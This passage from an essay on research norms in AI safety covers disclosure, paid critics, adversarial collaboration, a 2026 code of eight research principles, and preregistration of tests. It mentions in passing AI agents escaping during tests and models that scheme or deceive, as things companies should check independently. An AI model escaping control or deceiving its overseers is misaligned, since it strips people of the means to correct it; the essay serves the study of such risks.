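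The companies could strengthen their case before superintelligence exists by publishing which test results would make them stop training, keeping those conditions when a rival catches up, and letting outsiders run the tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept embedded evaluators, which should make the testing more independent if the evaluators can publish what they find. If escapes then became rarer as the agents became more capable, the claim would deserve more confidence.

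### Do institutional remedies work?

It is hard for people to apply such tests to themselves, particularly when their jobs depend on the answer. Institutions can apply some of the tests for them, though there is little evidence yet of how well this works in AI.

The simplest remedy is to make researchers disclose who pays them. Disclosure helps readers notice when organisations with the same message share a donor, but it may not make anyone less biased. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins with the help of advisers who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised didn't correct for it enough. Disclosing their interests could likewise make an AI company feel freer to oversell its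 safety work, or a campaign group that depends on alarmed donors feel freer to exaggerate the risks.

Funders can also pay for criticism, as some in the AI safety community have done with essay prizes. Nobody seems to have measured whether the prizes changed any funder's mind. In a 2001 study led by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, groups came up with more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when someone only played devil's advocate. This suggests that an organisation would do better to give a convinced sceptic a salary for two years than to ask its own staff to write objections for a week. AI companies could likewise pay people who think the companies' safety plans won't work.

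The method tested most directly is adversarial collaboration, in which opponents do research together. The 2023 study barely narrowed the gap between its two groups, but it showed which questions mattered to each of them. The method therefore seems better at identifying what a dispute is about than at resolving it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026) contains the most detailed proposal, a code of eight research principles that include independent verification and an explicit record of what remains uncertain. Reviewers score a paper on each principle at one of three levels. Because some results would help criminals or reveal commercial secrets, the code allows four degrees of disclosure. It certifies that outsiders can check the claims about a system, not that the system is safe.

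One of its rules is that researchers should examine every safety claim as though it were false. This is harder on good news than on bad, which makes sense when deciding whether to release a system, because a mistaken "safe" could do far more harm than a mistaken "dangerous". It would be a bad rule for estimating how likely catastrophe is. A paper that reports scheming in a model needs independent checks as much as one that reports none.

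In the pilot study of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations, four reported worst cases or deliberate attacks, and only one met the standard for openness. This suggests that the code might help more with letting others check the work than with admitting uncertainty, which is already common. In a separate trial on eight papers, the scores had an agreement statistic (kappa) of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that reviewers can apply the code consistently, but the planned validation still has to establish whether papers with high scores are more likely to be right.

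Evidence from medicine suggests that registering research plans publicly in advance can help limit motivated conclusions. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease funded by one US institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers began to register their plans this way, 17 found a benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. Other things changed over those years, but researchers who have declared what they will measure can't easily pick a more flattering outcome later. AI researchers could register their tests for deception in the same way, and state beforehand how they would distinguish deception from an honest mistake.

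Companies may be reluctant to be the first to adopt strict epistemic norms, because a company that does so alone will publish more of its failures than its rivals and may look less safe by comparison. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* treats this as a coordination problem and offers a scoring system meant for journals, conferences and funders as well as laboratories. If a major conference required an independent check for any claim that a model is safe or deceptive, every company that wanted to publish there would face the same rule.
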